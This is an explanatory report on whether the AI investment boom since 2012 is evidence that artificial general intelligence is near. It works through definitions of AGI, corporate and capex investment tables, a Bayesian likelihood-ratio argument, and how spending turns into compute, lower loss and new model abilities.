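# Does the AI investment boom since 2012 show that artificial general intelligence is near?

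## What does it mean to read investment as a sign that AGI is near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. People now disagree about whether such a system already exists, and forecasts of its arrival, often called timelines, run from next year to the next century. Investment in AI has grown enormously since 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2025, the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites forecasts of about twice that for 2026. Many people infer from sums like these that AGI must be close. This inference mixes the claim that money helps to bring AGI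 about with the claim that the spending shows what well-informed people expect.

### A loose claim and a stricter one

The loose form of the claim is that nobody would spend so much unless AGI were coming soon. Some investors do say it is coming soon. In January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, said "AGI is coming very, very soon" as he helped to launch Stargate, a plan for AI infrastructure in the United States. Hanna and Bender (2025) quote Son in *The Myth of AGI* as an example of how people who raise and spend money on AI talk about it.

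An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the biggest bet in history*, estimates that the hyperscalers have committed about $2.5 trillion to hardware that loses roughly a quarter of its value each year. These are the companies that build the largest cloud data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Assuming AI vendors keep a third of what their customers save, the purchases pay off only if AI makes 59% of American labour about 24% more productive within about four years. The essay argues that finance departments can do this arithmetic too, so they probably believe that AGI is coming soon.

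That last step does not follow, because an executive could expect a 24% rise in productivity across more than half the workforce without expecting machines that do most jobs as well as people. Such a rise would be extraordinary, but it would fall far short of that. The executive could also be sincere but wrong.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives a more careful version of the argument. It treats the investment of large technology firms as an implicit forecast by people with "skin in the game", who lose money if they are wrong. In the strongest form of the argument, the firms that buy the chips, or their close partners, see unreleased models and internal results before outsiders do. They would be less likely to spend on this scale if what they saw suggested that AGI was decades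 away. An outsider who learns of the spending should therefore think near-term AGI somewhat more likely than before, though the argument leaves open how much more likely.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions require more or less than this, and the predicted date of AGI depends on the definition. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the "full automation of labor", the median date was 2116. Sarma and colleagues say part of this 69-year gap arises because full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability, but they also list the gap as an example of how small changes in a survey question's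 wording can greatly shift the answers.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, show a smaller gap of the same kind. In October 2026 the median date was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for a "general" system, a harder target that includes robotics.

Different definitions do not explain all the disagreement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks. This is a higher bar than OpenAI's, yet they still give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They differ from the surveyed researchers about how fast AI is improving, and they had three more years of progress to look at.

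Sarma and colleagues also separate three moments that people can conflate when they give a single date: when a system with the ability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes the economy. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Software spreads much faster, but the distinction still matters when reading investment as a forecast, because investors earn most of their return from wide use. When investors expect returns is therefore a poor guide to when a laboratory will first have the system.

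Under the loosest definitions, AGI is already here. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) describes a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that the language models of that time qualified as AGI because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. On that view, most of the recent spending came after AGI arrived, so it cannot be a sign that AGI is near. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither of them named a definition or a test. Both lead companies that profit from the boom, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes more generally that many definitions come from the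 firms that sell the models.

One definition of AGI was based on profit. For years, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, so the two companies needed a more precise definition than the charter's. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the terms changed. According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors. In October 2025 the companies handed the decision to an independent expert panel, and in April 2026 they dropped the condition. Under the profit test, saying that investors expected AGI would have meant little more than saying that they expected a great deal of profit. The clause also gave Microsoft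 a reason to prefer that AGI arrive later, since its arrival would end the rights Microsoft was paying for.

### Which money

Totals for "AI investment" add together payments that people make for different reasons. Corporate research and development pays for scientists, engineers and experiments. Venture capital buys shares in young private companies. A venture investor can do well even when most of those companies fail, as long as one succeeds enormously, so the investor may back an AGI company while thinking AGI unlikely. An acquisition transfers an existing company to a new owner. Capital expenditure buys buildings and machines, many of which serve today's customers. Governments fund AI for defence, industrial policy or basic science, and need not expect a financial return.

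National accounts sort the spending by what it buys. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis divide AI's contribution to US growth into information-processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction. Takeovers and funding rounds are not on that list, because a change of ownership produces nothing by itself, but many headline totals include them.

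Adding the kinds of investment together can also count the same money more than once and so overstate confidence in AI. Amazon said in 2026 that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI said it planned to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Amazon's chips, according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). If OpenAI pays Amazon out of that investment and Amazon builds data centres with the payment, the same dollars could be counted as an investment in a private company, as OpenAI's computing bill and as Amazon's capex.

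The investment totals reflect fewer independent judgements than their size suggests. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) used transcripts of quarterly earnings calls to measure how positive companies were about AI. Among publicly traded US firms, all the growth in capital spending and research budgets came from the largest companies that were positive about AI. Anyone who treats the boom as the market's judgement is therefore relying mostly on the judgement of managers at a few very large firms.

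### Input and indicator

Investment could bear on AGI as an input or as an indicator. As an input, it pays for compute (the calculation used to train and run AI), researchers' time, and the chance to try many ideas at once. If these are what AGI needs, more money brings it closer. As an indicator, investment could reveal what informed people believe, because people who know something about AI's prospects act on that knowledge when they invest, and outsiders can infer their beliefs from their investments.

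The input claim can hold when the indicator claim fails. For example, a company with no view on AGI might buy a large stock of chips to rank advertisements. If its research team later trains better models on the spare chips, the purchase has brought AGI closer, but anyone who took it as a forecast would have been mistaken. The same is true of investors who merely copy one another, because their money buys as many chips as anyone else's.

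An investment can also be evidence about AGI without directly funding progress toward it. For example, an engineer who has seen a startling internal result might buy existing shares in an AI company from another shareholder. The company receives no money for research, but an observer who knew about the purchase would gain some evidence about the state of AI. Even large investments based on a well-informed belief in AGI could fail to produce it if current methods lack something essential and the money goes into more of the same methods.

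The two claims call for different evidence. How much ability an extra dollar buys is an engineering question, and the answer tests the input claim. The indicator claim depends on what investors know that others don't, and on whether they would have spent differently if they had expected AGI much later. Separating the claims also prevents a common kind of double counting. Some forecasting models already project AGI from trends in computing power and hardware investment. Someone who starts from such a model has already counted the money as an input, so the spending justifies a further increase in their estimate of how likely AGI is to be near only to the extent that it is evidence of investors' private knowledge.

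### How far a boom should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how large the revision should be. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, one chance for and four against. The rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

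odds after = odds before × P(boom | AGI within ten years) ÷ P(boom | no AGI within ten years)

Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability of AGI within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4. If a boom like the present one is twice as probable when AGI is near as when it is not, the odds become 2 to 4 and the probability rises to 33%. If the boom is only 1.1 times as probable, the odds become 1.1 to 4 and the probability rises to about 22%. The probability would reach 90%, which is roughly what the loose claim requires, only if the boom were 36 times as probable.

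Nearly everyone can agree that the spending is some evidence for near-term AGI. They disagree about the size of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a boom if AGI is near divided by its probability if AGI is distant. Heavy investment would be likely if AGI were less than ten years away, so the first probability is probably not far below 1. Most of the disagreement is about the second probability. A ratio of 2 implies that a boom like this would happen about half the time with AGI still distant, and a ratio of 36 implies less than 3% of the time.

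The case for a high ratio rests on scale and on private information. Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade, and Sarma and colleagues note that big technology firms now spend several hundred times that in a year. Sarma and colleagues also give the main reasons for a low ratio. A company may spend because it fears what would happen if a rival reached AGI first, even if it thinks AGI is improbable. A few very rich firms may spend heavily on any promising technology because they have few other uses for their cash that are as attractive. And the firms that invest most are often the ones that predict AGI soonest, so their forecasts and budgets are not independent. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls AGI's supposedly transformative effects central to the companies' sales pitch for investment. Where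 that is right, a forecast helps to raise money, and observers then cite the money as support for the forecast. Someone who has already raised their estimate that AGI is near because a chief executive predicted it should raise it much less when they learn that the same executive has ordered more chips.

A low ratio for the boom does not make investment irrelevant. Suppose such a boom would occur in 99% of cases where AGI is near and in 90% of cases where it is not. The ratio is 1.1, and seeing the boom takes the hypothetical person from 20% to 22%. Seeing no boom at all would have been ten times as probable with AGI distant, and would have cut the estimate to about 2%. It is therefore consistent to say that AGI would be hard to believe in without heavy investment, and that heavy investment does little to show it is near. (A boom that collapses is a different observation from a boom that never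 began, and needs its own ratio.)

### Whether it works, whether it pays, and when AGI comes

People arguing about an AI bubble (a rise in prices or investment that later earnings fail to justify) often mix up three questions: whether the technology works, whether its investors will profit, and when AGI will arrive. Answering one leaves the other two largely open.

*The biggest bet in history* notes that investors in fibre-optic cable in the 1990s were right about the internet but lost their money because competition took the profits. The essay also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in US business kept only about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. AI companies face similar pressure from models that anyone can download, which the essay says cost a twentieth as much as the leading models. Investors could therefore lose money even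 if AGI arrives on schedule and makes its customers rich, while a firm might earn a good return from coding assistants and customer service without ever coming near AGI.

Observers disagree about whether ordinary products could justify the present spending. Wachter and Wachter conclude that the five big firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in proportion to their capex, and they calculate that the investment projected through 2027 implies a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. Useful AI short of AGI might produce that growth in profits and productivity. The investor David Cahn, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, argues that the builders now depend on AGI itself to justify their spending. If Cahn is right, a continued boom is stronger evidence of expectations of AGI than it would be if the firms could meet Wachter and Wachter's condition by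 selling better software.

A company can be right that AGI will arrive within a decade and still lose money by buying chips too early. At the rate of decline that *the biggest bet in history* assumes, chips bought in 2025 will have lost about two-thirds of their value by 2029. If AGI arrived in 2034, a company that bought those chips in the hope of AGI could have lost most of what it spent.

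## How much has been invested in AI since 2012, and in what?

Two sets of figures cover most of the money that has gone into AI since 2012: what investors and acquirers pay for AI companies, and what the largest cloud companies spend on buildings and machines. The two overlap, so adding them would count some dollars twice. They also rose at different times and for different reasons, so "the boom since 2012" is several booms with different aims.

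The longest series of the first kind comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The series uses a database of deals from the analytics firm Quid. Its "corporate investment" figure is the sum of private investment (mostly venture capital and private equity), mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, and public share offerings. It excludes what a company spends on its own researchers and data centres, such as Google's internal AI budget.

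| Year | Global corporate investment in AI, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 |
| 2014 | 19.0 |
| 2015 | 25.4 |
| 2016 | 33.8 |
| 2017 | 53.7 |
| 2018 | 79.6 |
| 2019 | 103.3 |
| 2020 | 221.9 |
| 2021 | 360.7 |
| 2022 | 253.3 |
| 2023 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 253.0 |
| 2025 | 581.7 |

Investment over the thirteen years totaled about $2.2 trillion, not adjusted for inflation. More than a quarter of that came in 2025, including $214 billion in acquisitions. A business does not have to do AI research to be counted, since the database has categories for retail, legal services and advertising.

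### Buying the researchers, 2012–2016

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet at the University of Toronto on two graphics cards made for video games. Its success led companies to compete for the few people who knew how to build such networks. The three formed a company with no products, DNNresearch, and auctioned it. Google won in December 2012 with a bid of $44 million, according to Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021). In 2013, Facebook hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, to run a new AI laboratory. In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders had set out to build general intelligence. Press reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million.

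Of these, only the DeepMind purchase had much to do with AGI. Google and Facebook wanted software that could recognise speech, sort photographs and rank advertisements, and neural networks had suddenly become much better at such tasks. The famous deals were also a small part of total AI investment. Even at the highest reported price, DeepMind cost about 3% of what companies and investors put into AI in 2014.

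OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit organisation with $1 billion in pledges, of which much less arrived in its early years.

### Self-driving cars and software for every trade, 2016–2021

Corporate AI investment tripled between 2016 and 2019, and much of the best-known spending was on car technology. General Motors bought the self-driving company Cruise in 2016, and in 2017 Intel paid about $15.3 billion for Mobileye, which makes cameras and chips that help cars detect the road. That was more than all corporate AI investment in 2013. Researchers at the Brookings Institution counted roughly $80 billion of investment in self-driving technology between August 2014 and June 2017. Their count included chips and sensors as well as driving software, so it is not a share of the Stanford series, but it gives an idea of the scale.

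A self-driving car is a narrow product that has to do one difficult task very reliably. Investors could fund it without believing that a machine would ever do unrelated work, such as writing a legal brief. The same is true of most of what venture capitalists backed in these years, such as fraud detection, medical imaging and face recognition.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, tried to list the organisations that aimed at AGI. Its first survey, by Seth Baum in 2017, found 45 AGI projects in 30 countries. The largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European programme in neuroscience and computing. An update in 2020 found 72 projects in 37 countries, many of them small academic or hobbyist efforts. The surveys did not measure the projects' funding.

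The sums that are public suggest that AGI projects were a small part of the boom. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and DeepMind's accounts for that year show a loss of £477 million, which its parent company, Alphabet, had to cover. Together these come to less than 2% of the $103 billion in the Stanford series for 2019. (The DeepMind loss was internal spending and so lies outside the series. The comparison is only for scale.)

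Corporate AI investment rose most steeply in 2020 and 2021, when it more than tripled. Interest rates were close to zero, and money was flowing into technology companies of all kinds. No AI product comparable to ChatGPT was released in those years that could explain the increase.

### The laboratories raise money, 2023–2025

Corporate investment in AI fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023 and did not pass its 2021 peak until 2025. During that decline, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its much more capable successor, GPT-4, in 2023. Someone who judged how near AGI was by yearly investment would have concluded that it was getting further away in those two years.

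While total investment fell, money was moving towards the companies that train large models. Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to invest more in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, and Amazon announced that September that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had started. In 2025, private investment alone reached $344.7 billion, up 127.5% in a year. Almost half of it, $170.9 billion, went to companies that make generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), more than three times what they had raised in 2024.

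A few deals accounted for most of the money. Quid's database has about 5,500 private AI investments for 2025, and more than four-fifths of them were for under $50 million. Only 28 exceeded $1 billion, compared with 15 the year before. In March 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and in September Anthropic raised $13 billion at $183 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, newly founded by former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion in its first round. Quid's data end in 2025, and the sums have grown since. Amazon alone planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI in 2026, more than OpenAI's entire round the year before.

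The US government has spent far less on AI than private investors have. Federal contracts and grants for AI totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, by Stanford HAI's count, which is 7% of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025 alone. China is harder to compare because Quid's data does not cover its state-run investment funds. Private investment there was only $12.4 billion in 2025, but the state-run funds put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

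### The data-centre build-out, from 2024

Most of the present boom is capital spending by five companies that were already rich. Wachter and Wachter took their spending figures from the firms' annual reports and, for 2026, mainly from forecasts the firms had published by the spring. Their 2027 figures are estimates based on contracts, leases and growth to date, because no firm had given a number for that year. The table also shows the 2026 guidance the companies gave in the autumn.

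| $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, spring forecast | 2026, autumn guidance | 2027, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 90–95 (year to May 2027) | 105 |
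| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | see below | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | – | 3.4% |

Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and the spring forecasts put the 2026 rise at 98%. This boom therefore began more than a year after ChatGPT's release and more than a decade after AlexNet.

The four largest spenders together plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, up from $690 billion in the spring, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. The increase had come by July. In October, Microsoft lowered its figure, which reduced the top of the range by $5 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late and that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. The four spent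 more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $155 billion for all five firms in the whole of 2022.

An exact 2026 total for the five firms is impossible because Oracle's guidance of $90–95 billion is for a financial year that ends in May 2027 (Holloway 2026, *Oracle Q1 Results*). The total is $785–805 billion with Wachter and Wachter's calendar-year figure for Oracle, or $810–835 billion with Oracle's own guidance.

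Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will likely spend $1 trillion, close to the $985 billion that Wachter and Wachter estimate for the same four.

### What these totals leave out and count twice

News reports often quote a total for "the big five" without naming the companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives a total of up to $828 billion for 2026, but that total includes SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, instead of Oracle. SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, which accounted for about a quarter of its capital spending in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Wachter and Wachter take from its share prospectus.

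The other firms' budgets contain similar items. Amazon named robotics and satellites, as well as AI and chips, among the reasons for its $200 billion forecast for 2026. In the third quarter its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, and the remaining third or so went to its other businesses, including warehouses and delivery. A rough estimate of the AI build-out treats the $155 billion spent in 2022 as ordinary spending and subtracts it from later totals. About 59% of the 2025 total then counts as new, as does about 79% of the spring forecast for 2026. These shares could be too low or too high, because some of the 2022 spending was already for AI and some of the growth since then was not.

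The San Francisco Fed notes that the US national accounts have no AI category, so AI's share of American investment varies widely depending on what is counted. Data centres made up only 1% of private investment outside housing, while data-centre construction, software and information-processing equipment together made up a third of all business investment in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1947. Much of that software and equipment is unrelated to AI. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five firms' capex in 2025 equalled about 7% of all US private fixed investment.

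The share of GDP also needs care, because the five firms report what they spend worldwide, and Wachter and Wachter divide it by the output of the United States alone. A data centre that Microsoft builds in India raises the ratio but is not American investment. The 2.4% for 2026 is best read as a measure of how large the spending is relative to the US economy, like comparing a company's sales with a country's output.

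The table overstates growth in 2026 because it uses the companies' accounting years up to 2025 and calendar years for 2026. Microsoft's accounting year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so the switch skips several months of fast growth. By the quarterly figures that Wachter and Wachter quote, Microsoft spent about $83 billion in calendar 2025, against $65 billion in the table, and Oracle about $34 billion, against $21 billion. On that basis, the five firms spent roughly $412 billion in 2025, and the spring forecast implied growth of 83% in 2026 instead of 98%.

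Leases also hide spending. A company that rents a data centre for fifteen years is almost as firmly committed as one that builds it, but the rent may never appear as capex. Meta adds some lease payments to its published capex figure, while Amazon and Alphabet leave them out of the cash figures in the table. Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Meta has taken a 20% stake in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Other investors are funding most of that for now, and Meta will start paying rent on the projects in 2028 and 2029.

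Other companies are missing from the table. CoreWeave and its smaller rivals, sometimes called neoclouds, own data centres and rent out computing power, often to the same five firms. Together with xAI, they spent about $17 billion in 2024 and about $40 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter argue that including most of these companies would not count any spending twice, because the big firms record their payments to them as running costs. But some landlords' tenants may list the leased building among their own assets, so a total that included both companies would count the building twice. Oracle is also hard to count, because it houses equipment for Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, and some of its own customers pay for chips in advance or bring their own.

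Rising prices also inflate the dollar figures. When Meta raised its 2026 spending forecast by $10 billion in the spring, it gave higher component prices as the main reason. An increase like this may not buy any more machines, which matters if spending is used to measure how fast AI will improve.

### How much of the money was for AGI?

No accounts separate spending on AGI from other AI spending, but the figures for private investment give a rough range. In 2025 the largest category in Quid's data was "AI infrastructure, models, research and governance", with $143.2 billion, or 42% of the total. That share is probably too high, because the category includes firms that supply tools and computing power to any business as well as the laboratories that aim at AGI. The OpenAI and Anthropic rounds of March and September 2025 came to $53 billion, or 15%, which is too low because it leaves out xAI,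 Thinking Machines Lab and others. Somewhere between a sixth and two-fifths of private AI investment in 2025 therefore went to organisations with AGI among their aims. In 2019 the share was probably a few per cent.

The rest went to narrower uses. Companies that manage and process data raised $31.6 billion, those that connect everyday devices to the internet $14.6 billion, medical and healthcare firms $11.8 billion, and pharmaceutical firms $10.6 billion. Self-driving vehicles, a major hope of the previous decade, raised $7.9 billion, a little over 2% of the total.

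Capital expenditure is harder to divide, because companies disclose what they bought but say much less about who will use it. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest to data centres. A cost estimate for a large AI campus, which Wachter and Wachter cite from the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, gives a similar split, with about $28 billion per gigawatt of capacity for chips and other equipment and $13 billion for the building and its power supply. The same equipment can run a bank's database, serve a chatbot's users or train a new model.

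When the companies explain the spending to shareholders, they mostly talk about customers. Alphabet and Amazon told investors in 2025 that they were building to meet demand for cloud services and AI. Fitzgerald, who counts how often each firm's executives mention superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) on earnings calls, found no mentions by Amazon or Google in October 2026. Meta has a laboratory named after superintelligence, but it also told investors that its AI product Muse takes a great deal of computing power to run. Shareholders want to hear about revenue, so these statements do not rule out other motives.

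The computing bills of the AGI laboratories give a lower limit. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025 and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Stanford HAI reproduces. Most of this was rent for cloud capacity. Their combined $23.1 billion was about 6% of the five firms' capex that year. Rent pays for a year's use, while capex buys machines that last for several years, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, the ratio suggests that the two best-known independent AGI companies were using a small part of what the cloud companies were building.

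Adding everything that Alphabet and Meta spent would bring the figure to $186 billion, or nearly half of the total. There is some reason to include it, because Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory pursue very general AI on their parent companies' machines. But the higher figure also includes the servers behind YouTube and Instagram, which aren't AGI research. Since the lower figure omits DeepMind entirely, the true share for 2025 is probably somewhere between the two and well below half. Alphabet and Meta do not publish the numbers needed to estimate it more closely.

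Even laboratories that aim at AGI spend much of their money on other things. OpenAI and Anthropic use part of their computing to answer customers' questions rather than for research, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay $6.5 billion for io, a start-up led by the designer Jony Ive, to make consumer devices. Conversely, a model that a company trains to sell as a coding assistant may also be a step towards AGI, in which case there may be no fact about which purpose the money was for.

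The laboratories' share of the build-out is likely to grow. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a contract to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, nearly four times what OpenAI spent on all its computing in 2025. Amazon's plans for 2027 rest partly on OpenAI's order for two gigawatts of its chips and on an agreement for Anthropic to use up to five more gigawatts. If the laboratories can pay for these contracts, organisations that openly aim at AGI will become some of the largest customers of a build-out that began mainly as an expansion of cloud computing. However, much of the money has yet to come in from customers and investors.

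## How does money turn into more capable AI?

Companies buy chips and electricity and hire skilled staff. The chips supply compute, which laboratories divide between training models, running experiments and serving customers. More compute, and better methods of using it, reduce the errors in a model's predictions. A model that predicts well can then learn useful skills through further training. Some of the money doesn't go toward improving models, and some buys less than it once did, so the size of the investment alone is a poor guide to how much closer it brings AGI.

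### From dollars to compute

AI laboratories spend much of their revenue on computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, or 55% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company plans to spend far more and to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

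Electricity use is a good indication of what this money has bought so far. OpenAI is the only frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold in those two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

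The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has also grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI*, Epoch AI's page of running estimates. But a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so much of the money that companies commit in 2026 will not add any compute until 2028.

Much of the world's AI compute is used outside the leading AI laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10–15% of it at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together were probably using less than half. About half of OpenAI's share in 2025 went to answering users' questions, and the other half to research and training. On those figures, OpenAI was using roughly 5–7.5% of the world's AI compute to build better models.

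### From compute to lower error

A language model starts with pretraining, in which a neural network reads trillions of fragments of text and learns to predict what comes next. A number called the loss measures how far off its predictions are. The loss falls in a regular way as compute grows, and researchers call this regularity a scaling law, although it is only a pattern in measurements. In its simplest form:

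loss = E + A ÷ C^α

C is the compute used in training. E is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because some text is inherently unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fitted a curve of this form to small language models, with E at 1.9.

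The exponent α determines how much additional compute reduces error, and it is small. Suppose it is 0.15, roughly the value implied by measurements that DeepMind published in 2022. Ten times as much compute then removes 29% of the removable error, which is the part above E. The next tenfold increase removes 29% of what is left. Halving the removable error takes about 100 times as much compute, and halving it again takes about 10,000 times the original amount.

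Under a scaling law, a laboratory that added the same $1 billion to its training budget every year would improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. To keep cutting the error by the same percentage each year, it would have to multiply its compute by the same factor each year. Spending that repeatedly doubles is therefore what a steady pace of improvement requires, and it doesn't show that progress is accelerating.

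### From lower error to new abilities

Nobody has a formula for working out what a model can do from its loss. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific abilities will appear, even when overall performance improves smoothly.

An improvement that looks modest on a test of single steps can take a model from nearly useless to fairly useful on a long task, because errors multiply. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by Benjamin Todd of the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, uses the example of booking a hotel, which takes tens of steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 12% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%.

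Further training after pretraining has produced some of the largest recent gains. To teach a model to reason, a laboratory gives it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical puzzles, and has it write out its reasoning. When the answer is right, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make similar reasoning more likely. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written for people with PhDs. In 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn an existing model, GPT-4o, into o1, which scored 70%, about as well as people with PhDs.

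This stage, reinforcement learning, was cheap at first. The Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results with about $1 million of compute for reinforcement learning, very little compared with the cost of pretraining runs at the time. But the method had not worked on earlier models, whose reasoning went wrong too often to produce enough right answers to reinforce. The large gain in ability therefore depended on both a clever idea and expensive pretraining.

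Companies can also get more ability from a trained model by paying for it to work longer on a question. OpenAI's models wrote more than 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) while solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. 80,000 Hours estimates that paying 100,000 times the usual price for an answer can provide abilities that would otherwise be about two years away.

Together these methods have sped up measured progress. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of ability. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

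### How much of the growth is money?

Researchers use "effective compute" to measure hardware and methods together. If a new method lets a laboratory reach the same performance with half the calculation, its effective compute has doubled, even though it has bought no new chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) splits the yearly growth in effective compute into three estimated factors: 1.5 for better hardware at the same price, 2.5 for larger hardware budgets, and 3 for algorithmic progress. These multiply to 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. Other estimates are similar, but the differences matter when they compound over several years.

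| Growth per year | Better hardware | Larger budgets | Algorithmic progress | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | 1.5× | 2.5× | 3× | about 10× |
| 80,000 Hours | 1.7× | 2.5× | 3× | 12× |
| Bengio and colleagues | 5× for hardware and budgets together | | 2–6× | 10–30× |
| Epoch AI | 1.49× | 3.5× | no estimate | 5× before algorithmic progress |

Epoch AI's figure for budgets is the highest because it measures the cost of the leading training runs, while Genewein and colleagues estimate investment in AI hardware more generally. The compute used in leading runs has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, much faster than the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which now grows by a factor of 2.5 a year.

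Laboratories have increased training compute partly by using more chips at once and partly by training for longer. The length of leading runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they will last about nine months. Beyond that length, a laboratory would do better to start later with newer chips and methods.

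The estimates in *From AGI to ASI* imply that larger budgets account for 38% of the growth in effective compute, better hardware for 17% and algorithmic progress for 45%. These shares are measured on a logarithmic scale because the three factors multiply. If budgets stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 4.5 a year.

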